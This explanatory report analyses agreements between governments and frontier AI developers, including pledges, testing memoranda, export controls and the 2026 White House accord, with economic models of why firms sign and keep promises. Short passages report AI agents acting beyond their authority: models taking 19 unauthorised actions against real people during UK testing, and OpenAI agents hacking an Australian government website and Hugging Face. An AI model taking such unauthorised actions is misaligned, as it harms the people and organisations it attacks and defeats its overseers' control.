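# Agreements between states and AI developers: what an impartial framework for developer obligations would need to specify

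## What is an agreement between a state and an AI developer?

In an agreement between a state and an AI developer, a company that builds AI models takes on duties towards a government, usually in return for something. Some of these agreements are contracts, while others consist of a joint statement and a press conference. Statutes don't require companies' agreement, but they are relevant too because legislators have so far tended to write into law what companies were already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and proposals from US states, the EU and industry. It finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest bills close to industry practice became law.

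The companies in question are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest level of capability of their time, so the group changes as the technology advances. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an advocacy article, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop frontier models in the United States, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. The American group is small, which probably helps to explain why the US government has so often negotiated with it instead of legislating.

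### What each side wants

Governments want access to models so they can examine them before public release. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which invites developers to give the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Governments also want to be warned when something goes wrong. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, though LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes legal uncertainty about which incidents they must report. Governments want safeguards as well, to stop people from misusing a model or stealing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

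States also want to use the models themselves. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs the national security agencies to work with industry so that their staff have the most advanced models broadly available, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A developer mostly wants predictability. It plans releases, signs up customers and raises money on the assumption that it can go on selling its product. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observed that the risk of the government switching off Anthropic's models was a concern for the company's planned share listing. Developers also want federal contracts, and Bove noted that Anthropic relies heavily on them. Finally, developers want legal protection. This can be a safe harbour, which shields a company that follows a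 specified standard, or preemption, in which federal law displaces US state law, so that a company would not have to meet different rules in each state.

Developers also ask for their rivals to be held to the same rules. Anthropic called for rules "applied equally across frontier model developers" in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must settle the rules. Both companies have an interest in such rules, since a large developer can afford compliance costs that a small one cannot. But smaller and open-source laboratories told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that they worry a review process built around the leading developers will steer customers towards "government-approved" products.

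### Which models count, and who tests them

Any set of obligations must specify which models it covers. The most common criterion is a compute threshold, based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU attaches light duties to models from 10^23 FLOP and its heaviest duties to models from 10^25. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, starts at 10^26 and reserves its main duties for developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The choice of threshold greatly affects how many models are covered. Of the models the research group Epoch AI was tracking in May 2026, CSIS counted three above 10^26 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26.

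Compute is only a proxy for danger, and a small, efficiently trained model can be dangerous while falling below a compute threshold. The US order of June 2026 therefore relies on capability. Agencies measure a model's hacking ability in a classified benchmarking process, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". This is closer to what the government worries about, but developers have to ask where their models stand against a classified benchmark, while they can calculate compute themselves.

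Most large developers have also written a safety framework, which describes how they test for severe risks and what they do when they find them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. A typical framework names a capability, such as helping a person with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, and sets out the protections the company will add once a model has it. All twelve frameworks describe protections for released models, but only eight give conditions for halting development.

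Pre-release testing is meant to find out what a model can do before the public has it. Testers often work on a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, to learn what the model could do if those safeguards failed. In an independent evaluation, the testers come from outside the company and have no financial stake in the result. California and New York removed a requirement for independent evaluation from their bills before passage, Illinois kept it, and the EU's code of practice includes it with exceptions. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired one of the code's working groups, argues that companies should not "grade their own homework".

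Three public bodies do most of this work in the West. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. CAISI tests models under agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models.

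The UK AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation. Testing carries risks too. Nolan reported that during the institute's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, after the institute had given them internet access and turned off some of their safeguards.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has statutory authority to supervise compliance with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can apply the strictest of those rules to a model even when the model falls below the compute threshold.

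### The forms an arrangement can take

The table runs from the weakest legal form to the strongest.

| Form | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | The companies that sign, as a matter of honour | Nobody directly | Each company, for itself |
| Testing agreement | One developer and one agency | The two parties, mainly by walking away | The two parties |
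| Procurement contract | The developer and the agency that buys | Either party, under contract law | The two parties |
| Conditions attached to the lifting of an order | One developer | The department that issued the order, by issuing it again | The same department, in talks with the developer |
| Code of practice tied to a law | The companies that sign | The regulator, through the law behind the code | The regulator and those it brings into the drafting |
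| Statute | Every developer that meets the criteria | The authority that the law names, and the courts | The legislature |

A pledge is easy to make. In September 2026, for example, six companies signed an accord at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism for it.

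Testing agreements are more specific, since they set out who may examine which models and when. In the United States they take the form of memoranda of understanding, which usually record intentions and seldom create duties a court would enforce. They also change with politics. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2024 agreements had been renegotiated to match the new commerce secretary's directives.

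Procurement contracts have legal force, but only over what the government buys. A clause on how soldiers may use a model does not cover the version sold to everyone else. The prospect of winning or losing these contracts influences developers beyond what the clauses cover. *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight* (Whitford, 2026) described federal contracts as the administration's mechanism of influence over frontier developers.

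Conditions attached to lifting an order are the oddest item on the list. When the Commerce Department withdrew the export controls it had placed on two Anthropic models in June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had agreed to detect and fix security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity (Outlook Business, *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*). Anthropic published a longer list of commitments and presented it as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so the public has two descriptions of what may be one agreement. Its legal form places it in the middle of the table, but it could go at the top for its practical force, because the original order led Anthropic to suspend both models for every user.

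The EU's code of practice, by contrast, spells out measures for meeting four broadly worded duties that the AI Act places on developers of the most capable models: evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity. A company may decline to sign the code, but it must still comply with the Act and show that it does by other means.

A statute can also make a company's own document legally binding. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but each company still chooses much of the content, including the thresholds at which it will act.

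### Five tests of impartiality

None of these forms is impartial or partial by nature. A pledge can treat every signatory alike, and a legislature can draft a statute around one company. An impartial framework is one that passes five tests:

1. The rules are public.
2. The rules exist before the case arises.
3. Like cases get like treatment, whichever the company and whoever holds office.
4. The decider has no stake in the outcome.
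5. The developer can challenge the decision before somebody other than the decider.

The tests concern procedure. A government can reach the right decision through a bad process. The Center for American Progress, which harshly criticized the June 2026 controls, concedes that they may have been legitimate and that another administration might also have imposed them.

National security limits how much a government can publish, because attackers can use a published test as a guide. In a letter urging Trump to release the review framework that his officials wrote under the June order, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups accepted that the government may have to withhold parts of it, but asked for its standards, requirements and structure. That seems like the right line, since a company can prepare for a test without seeing the questions, but it needs to know that the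 test exists and what happens if it fails.

The second test is hard to meet because new capabilities arrive within months, and legislators cannot list every dangerous one in advance. But they can settle beforehand who decides, on what kind of evidence and how quickly. The June order was supposed to supply some of these rules, yet the controls on Anthropic came ten days later. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the instrument as an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement by notifying a particular company.

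Treating similar cases alike requires an agreed measure of similarity. Two models may match in training compute but differ in hacking ability, or match in both but differ in their safeguards, so the third test cannot be applied until somebody sets the criteria for coverage. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the June order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined.

The same order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, under section 5(c), a standard clause in such documents. A developer with a grievance therefore has to sue under some other law, which is possible but uncertain. Fried reports that when Anthropic contested a Defense Department decision to label it a supply-chain risk, a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the label in March 2026, but an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label in April.

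### One government in several roles

The fourth test is the hardest for the US government to meet at present. Lutnick oversees CAISI, which tests the models, and he signed the letter that restricted Anthropic's models. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that within a week he was leading talks at the G7 summit on expanding access to advanced models, while the administration was also running a programme to promote American AI exports. An official in that position has reasons to be both strict and lenient, and a developer cannot know which will weigh more in its own case.

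The government is also a large customer. Bove recounts that the supply-chain label followed Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A buyer may refuse to buy from a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but a problem arises when it can also restrict what the supplier sells to others.

The state may also become a shareholder in the developer. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 US government deals for shares or warrants since the start of Trump's second term, including one for 9.9% of the chip maker Intel. OpenAI has suggested giving the government 5% of its shares. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary and says a deal would probably need an act of Congress, but that it would give the government a vested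 interest in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that no government can credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once without firewalls between the roles.

A conflict of roles does not prove that anyone acted on it. The administration justified the June controls on national security grounds, saying hostile actors might get around the models' safeguards. The Center for American Progress points to the earlier quarrel with the Pentagon and sees little reason to give the administration the benefit of the doubt. Without published criteria to check the decision against, outsiders, including rival developers trying to work out whether they could face similar controls, have no good way to tell which account is closer to the truth.

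## What have governments and developers agreed so far?

Leading AI developers first made joint promises to a government in July 2023, when seven companies met President Biden at the White House. Developers have since made an international pledge, a growing set of testing agreements and, in September 2026, a one-page accord with President Trump. All of these depend on the companies' consent, but they differ considerably in how precisely they specify what a company has to do.

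### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments in 2023. The most concrete was to red-team models before release, which means having testers inside and outside the company try to get harmful behaviour out of them. This testing was to cover biology, hacking and self-replication. In *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, the Center for AI Safety welcomed this promise and another to share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The companies also agreed to protect the weights of unreleased models, take reports of vulnerabilities from outsiders, publish what they knew about a model's limits, and work on ways to mark AI-generated content. The last two commitments, to research societal risks and to apply AI to major social problems, are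 closer to statements of interest than to duties.

The wording gave the companies a lot of discretion. It contained no dates and, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* pointed out, applied only to future models more capable than those already available. A company that had promised outside red-teaming could pick the testers and decide what to do about their findings. The Atlantic's *AI Companies Are Trying to Have It Both Ways* (2023) observed that the companies were already taking many of the promised steps. Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project told the magazine that this was a "dream scenario" for AI firms, in which they could ease the pressure for regulation while carrying on as before.

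Eight more companies joined that September, including Adobe, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir and Salesforce (Saenz, *White House Secures A.I. Safeguard Agreements From Eight Additional Tech Companies*). The original signatories had said they meant the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such regulation, so the 2023 pledge arguably still applies to all the signatories.

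The next pledge was international and much more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* lists Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI among them, and a few others joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework had to name thresholds at which a model's risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them.

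The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This is the strongest promise in any of the joint pledges, since it could in principle require a company to give up a product. But each company sets its own thresholds, on which it may consult its home government, and judges for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. It may also leave details out of its published framework if they would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets. Anybody could at least check, at the February 2025 deadline, whether a company had published a framework.

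### Agreements to test models

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a testing agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI the following year. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. Both companies later renegotiated their agreements. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

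NIST's announcement of the May agreements describes testing models, often with weakened safeguards, for capabilities that matter for national security. CAISI cannot delay or block a release under these agreements. If its testers find that a model is alarmingly good at hacking, they can tell the developer, but the developer can still release it.

NIST does not appear to have published the agreements in full, so the public knows them mainly from press releases. The terms matter because a developer that gives CAISI an unreleased model is giving it to the Commerce Department, which imposed the June export controls. The full texts would show whether the agreements limit what the department may do with the test results, and whether all five companies got the same terms. Without them, outsiders cannot make even the simplest check for impartiality, which is to compare what two similar companies have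 agreed to.

The British government has published the memoranda of understanding it signed with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. They are short, create no legal obligations and deal only partly with safety. The OpenAI memorandum covers the use of AI in public services and investment in data centres, as well as sharing technical information with the AI Security Institute. The arrangement with Google DeepMind includes joint safety research and access for British scientists to the company's research tools.

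The published agreements show what each side hopes to get, and here the state is a prospective customer and a host for investment as well as a tester. A British official who wanted to publish an embarrassing evaluation of one of these models would have to reckon with colleagues who want the same company to build a data centre. The difficulty of one government playing several roles, which the American disputes have made visible, therefore also exists where relations are friendly, though this doesn't mean that the institute has softened any finding.

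### Chinese companies

Zhipu AI's signature in Seoul is the best-known promise by a Chinese developer, but Chinese companies have also made commitments at home. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed AI safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which works under the guidance of government ministries. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety practices, and research the risks of advanced systems.

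These promises resemble the American ones of 2023 more than the Seoul commitments. The companies did not promise to set risk thresholds or to stop developing a model that crosses one, so Zhipu, one of the signatories, has made a more demanding promise abroad than at home. The Chinese pledge also has much more law behind it than the American promises had in 2023 and 2024. Since 2023 companies have had to register generative AI services with the authorities and pass a security assessment before offering them to the Chinese public, so a voluntary text can be vague where the state has other powers.

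### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump had lunch with nearly two dozen technology executives, and he and six of them signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It came out under the title *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The six executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI because Sam Altman was at the company's developer conference.

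Hindustan Times listed guests who attended but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. The commentator thezvi, in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, thought it unclear whether Microsoft and Amazon had declined or had not been asked. Either way, their absence from the signatories is odd, given what they had signed before.

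| Company | White House pledge, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | US testing agreement by May 2026 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Attended only |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | Attended only |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
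| Nvidia | Yes, in September | Yes, later | No | Yes |

The accord came together very quickly. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg had started thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that he pitched the idea at the dinner, which was for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, and then wrote the draft. If so, the head of one of the six companies wrote the rules for all of them. Zuckerberg's role may also explain why Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, since, according to thezvi, the three had opposed a standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning.

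Taken as a whole, the text of about 300 words is probably most fairly called a promise. The statement that each company "should" implement four layers of controls and audits sounds like advice, but at the end the signatories declare that each of their companies is "committed" to doing so. News reports differed on its force. ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* described the document as mandating the four layers, whereas Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, stressed the "should" and noted that the document has no legal weight.

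#### Internal controls

Each company is to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (roughly, whether they behave as their developer intends) in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, during training as well as deployment. This improves on the companies' 2023 promise to test models before release, because a model can do damage while it is still inside the company.

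The controls must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". This clause is presumably a response to recent incidents. Eastland mentions a series of hacks by OpenAI's agents in the preceding months, including one against an Australian government website, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents of this type. The clause is also the most demanding in the accord because it commits the companies to a result, while most of the text concerns procedures. Read literally, it means a developer has broken its commitment if its agent hacks into someone's server.

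The accord, however, has no equivalent of the Seoul thresholds. A company that finds its model can help somebody make a pathogen must remedy any "issues", but the text does not define the term. The companies also do not agree to hold back a model or stop training it.

#### A team to check the controls

The companies also agreed to "empower" an internal team to make sure the controls work and the company fixes any problems. The board clause distinguishes the people who operate the controls from the internal auditors, so the checkers are presumably a separate group. The wording doesn't specify what power this team should have, and would fit either a team that can delay a release or one that only writes memos.

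#### An external auditor

Next, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Under this wording, an auditor checks the company's controls only against what the company meant them to do, and could honestly report that they are operating as intended even if they are weak by design. An evaluator who tests the model itself would be more likely to notice a problem, but the text allows either.

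The accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Companies may choose their own evaluators and decide whether to publish the findings, according to Business Today's *Trump’s AI push*. The accord also does not define what makes an auditor independent. It does not rule out auditors that earn most of their income from the company they audit, which gives them a financial stake in being hired again.

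#### A board committee

Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors should receive reports from the teams that operate the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensure that the company deals with what they find. thezvi doubted that having such a committee would make much difference, since OpenAI already had one before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that committee either was not kept informed or failed to act. According to Duball, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that staff concerns about the security of OpenAI's models had gone unheeded for months before the hack.

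Reports under the accord go to the board, and no government body receives them. The accord gives no role to CAISI, which already tests models from four of the six signatories. It does not define a frontier model, set any deadline, or specify any consequence for a company that does nothing. Trump called the accord morally binding and compared it to a constitution.

#### The clause on meetings

The statement that the companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices" may matter more than the four layers. Competitors who meet to agree on standards have to worry about antitrust law. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, Amodei had been calling on companies to slow the frontier of AI development together, and had noted that they would need a narrow government waiver to discuss it. A lawsuit had already accused Anthropic, OpenAI,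 xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products.

thezvi regards the sentence as close to an antitrust waiver in practice, while conceding that the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could still sue. It seems unlikely that an administration would prosecute companies for holding meetings that the president had endorsed in writing. But the accord covers standards and best practices, and doesn't mention slowing down, which is the part most likely to be illegal. An informal assurance is also only as good as the government that gives it. A later administration could take a different view of the same meetings, and private plaintiffs are free to do so now.

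### Arguments for and against the accord

The accord's clearest advantage is speed. The companies had a text within about a week of the dinner, while Congress had spent years on the subject without result. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that consensus was "elusive" and that technical progress had made an earlier House AI task force's recommendations obsolete. A law written in 2024 would probably not have included a clause about agents breaking into other people's systems.

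Trump argued that frontier models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into. Developers know their systems best, and in a young field it may be sensible to let them try different methods before a regulator fixes one. Londono (2026) makes this argument in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He values the accord's flexibility and the companies' freedom to choose an auditor, and suggests that the FTC might be able to act against a company that breaks a public promise. But he thinks the accord leaves the government's role unclear.

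The accord also changed the administration's position on outside evaluation. Officials had distrusted outside evaluators, partly because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slower AI development. Eastland recalls that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, had dismissed such assessments as "pseudoscience". Sacks was at the lunch where Trump endorsed them. Trump also had a political motive, because an election was five weeks away and more than seven in ten voters in a Quinnipiac poll preferred candidates who backed stricter guardrails. Still, companies will find it harder to argue that outside audits are unreasonable when an administration so hostile to regulation has endorsed them.

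The most common criticism of the accord is that the companies promised what they were already doing. AI Central's newsletter article *Incumbent Advantage* claims that every signatory already has the four layers and had publicly asked for more. The Center for AI Safety says more cautiously that the commitments do not seem to go much beyond existing ones, noting that Anthropic and OpenAI had both recently said they would give outside evaluators "employee-like access". The accord probably changes little for those two companies, but this is less clear for Nvidia or xAI. The signatories' later agreement to form internal teams and hire auditors by a set date suggests that at least some of them had work to do.

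AI Central also charges that the accord favours large companies. The accord does not burden companies outside it for now, but according to its text, it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law some day. If Congress did so, the six would already be complying with rules they had written, while smaller developers and those that release their models' weights openly would have to build safety departments from scratch. This is a reasonable worry, but Congress could adjust the duties for company size, as California did in SB 53.

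Other critics object to self-regulation itself. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the accord "a recipe for disaster". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public suffers the consequences of their unsafe decisions. Even a good internal auditor does not change that incentive. The signatories were themselves unsure how much they had settled. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start, while Sacks treated the matter as settled, as Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

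### What has followed

The administration's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) describes a 120-day window, which would close in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle rapid progress in AI. The task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers, to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

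On 3 December the task force met the six companies and filled one of the accord's gaps by agreeing on dates. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. It should have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The date for the board committee is the least firm. The companies "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

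The dates make it possible to catch a company that does nothing, which the September text did not. It is a little strange, however, that the auditors arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to check. They may have to help write those standards, which would leave them less well placed to criticize them. The White House also describes the auditor's task as monitoring "model safety", which is broader than checking whether controls work as intended. This may be loose drafting, but if the companies take the broader wording seriously, auditors would have to look at the models themselves.

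The officials the developers deal with have also changed. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. One of his deputies on it is Andrew Ferguson, who as FTC chairman has described the developers' safety campaign as a way of shutting out competitors. Companies that rely on informal approval for their meetings now report their progress to a group that includes one of the country's two main antitrust enforcers.

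The commitments remain voluntary, and the timetable sets no deadline for completing the audits. The task force's 120 days could therefore end before it has seen any of them.

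## Why do developers sign, and do they keep their promises?

Before frontier AI developers existed, economists studied why polluters sign agreements with governments. From the early 1990s, companies and governments signed hundreds of voluntary agreements, many of them in Europe, in which the companies promised to cut pollution. Segerson and Miceli modelled a company that signs because it expects a law if it refuses, first in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and then in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998).

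### What a company will pay to avoid a law

In this model, a company accepts an agreement if:

cost of the agreement ≤ probability of a law × cost of complying with that law

Suppose a statute on testing and security would cost a developer $200 million a year. If the developer sees a 30% chance of the statute passing, refusing to sign has an expected cost of $60 million a year, so it should accept an agreement costing up to that much. If it sees a 5% chance, it should accept one costing no more than $10 million a year. The government can therefore get commitments worth six times as much when its threat is more credible, even though the developer's models are equally dangerous in both cases.

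Governments have reasons to accept less than the statute would give them. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) points out that an agreement is certain, while a bill may fail, and that an agreement saves the effort of passing one. When a government negotiates with a single company, there is always some agreement that both sides prefer to the uncertain outcome of legislation, and their bargaining strength determines how demanding it is.

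The White House pledge of 2023 fits this model quite well. Congress was not close to passing a law, and the companies agreed mostly to things they were already doing. The accord of September 2026 is harder to explain, because the threat of legislation had grown by then. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), notes that California, New York and Illinois had passed frontier AI laws and that the Senate Commerce Committee was planning to consider a federal one. Perhaps the companies expected any federal law to be mild. It may also matter that the government negotiating the accord was not pressing for a strict law as the alternative.

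A company can also weaken the threat of a law before talks begin. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator can make a law more likely by working harder for it, but has less reason to do so if the company has already dealt with part of the problem. Suppose the developer in the example adopts $20 million of safeguards on its own. If the chance of a law stayed at 30%, the most it would accept in total would rise from $60 million to $74 million (30% of $200 million, plus 70% of the $20 million it would be spending anyway). But if the safeguards cut the chance to 20%, the most it would accept would fall to $56 million.

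Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that self-regulation leaves society worse off when a negotiated agreement follows it, and better off when the regulator can only legislate. This is some reason to be suspicious of safety frameworks that developers publish before any law requires them. But their model doesn't account for legislators learning from what companies do, and California built SB 53 around frameworks developers had already written.

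### When a promise is worth keeping

Once a company has signed, it faces a different calculation. If it cares only about money, it keeps its promise when:

cost of keeping the promise ≤ chance of detection × sanction

Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, observes that almost no voluntary agreements with polluters are legally binding, so the regulator's only sanction is to seek the law that the agreement was meant to avoid. This sanction is weak. Suppose the developer has signed the $60 million package, outsiders have a 50% chance of noticing a breach, and if they notice it, the 30% chance of a $200 million law returns. The expected sanction is then only $30 million, so the developer does better by signing and not complying.

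Better detection would help, and so would public anger. If exposure of the breach raised the chance of a law to 60%, the expected sanction would be back at $60 million. Delay weakens the sanction, because a cost that arrives in three years matters less than one that arrives now. Glachant notes that a polluter may sign with no intention of complying, to postpone legislation. This seems a greater danger in AI than in most industries, since a developer that thinks the next two years will decide the market has a lot to gain from two years without a law.

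These models leave out several other motives. Fleckinger and Glachant acknowledge a separate line of research in which companies behave well because customers, employees or investors reward them for it. Delmas and Terlaak (2017), in *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements*, add that companies can use agreements to develop new skills before their competitors do.

Employees probably matter more in AI than in most polluting industries, because developers compete hard for a fairly small number of researchers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and likes the idea, though he worries that candidates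 may name a practice just to seem a good fit.

Executives may also believe what they say about the dangers. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). No statute required the pause. But it followed a series of hacks by OpenAI's agents, and another would have been very expensive for the company, so it's difficult to separate sincerity from self-interest.

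### When restraint helps a rival

When more than one company is involved, each would prefer that the others make the effort. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate this with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The government wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16, and will tax both firms at $4 a unit if they don't do so voluntarily. Each cell shows firm A's earnings first, then firm B's.

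| | Firm B takes part | Firm B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A takes part** | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| **Firm A does not** | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

If both firms take part, each cuts two units and earns $96. But either firm could do better by dropping out and leaving the other to cut all four units. The remaining firm would earn only $84, but it would keep cutting because stopping would trigger the tax and reduce its earnings to $64. The government therefore reaches its target even though one firm has done nothing. Dawson and Segerson find that with many firms, too, some take part, others free-ride, and the agreement survives.

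AI developers are in a worse position for two reasons. A firm can cut four units of pollution on everybody's behalf, but a careful developer can't cancel out the danger from a careless rival's model. A developer that slows down may also lose customers, staff and investors to one that doesn't. If the lone participant in the table earned $50 instead of $84, each firm would do better by staying out, whatever the other did. Both would then earn $64 each, although they could have earned $96 each by cooperating.

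Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people in the industry describe their situation in much the same way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view among American developers that progress might soon have to slow, but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

### The proposals to slow down together

The call came first from employees, more than 1,200 of whom signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. The statement asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wanted different things. The Decoder reported that John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would prefer laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government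 steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

In September Amodei took up the phrase, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed, and Elon Musk also responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shared Amodei's concern about a commercial race but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, since Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that keeps every company in its current place benefits the leader. This is a good reason for somebody else to set the terms, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

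On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up. According to NDTV Profit, the criteria for passing the first limit should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI also said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. This is an obstacle to cooperation, because a company that can't see whether others are holding back has to assume that they may not be.

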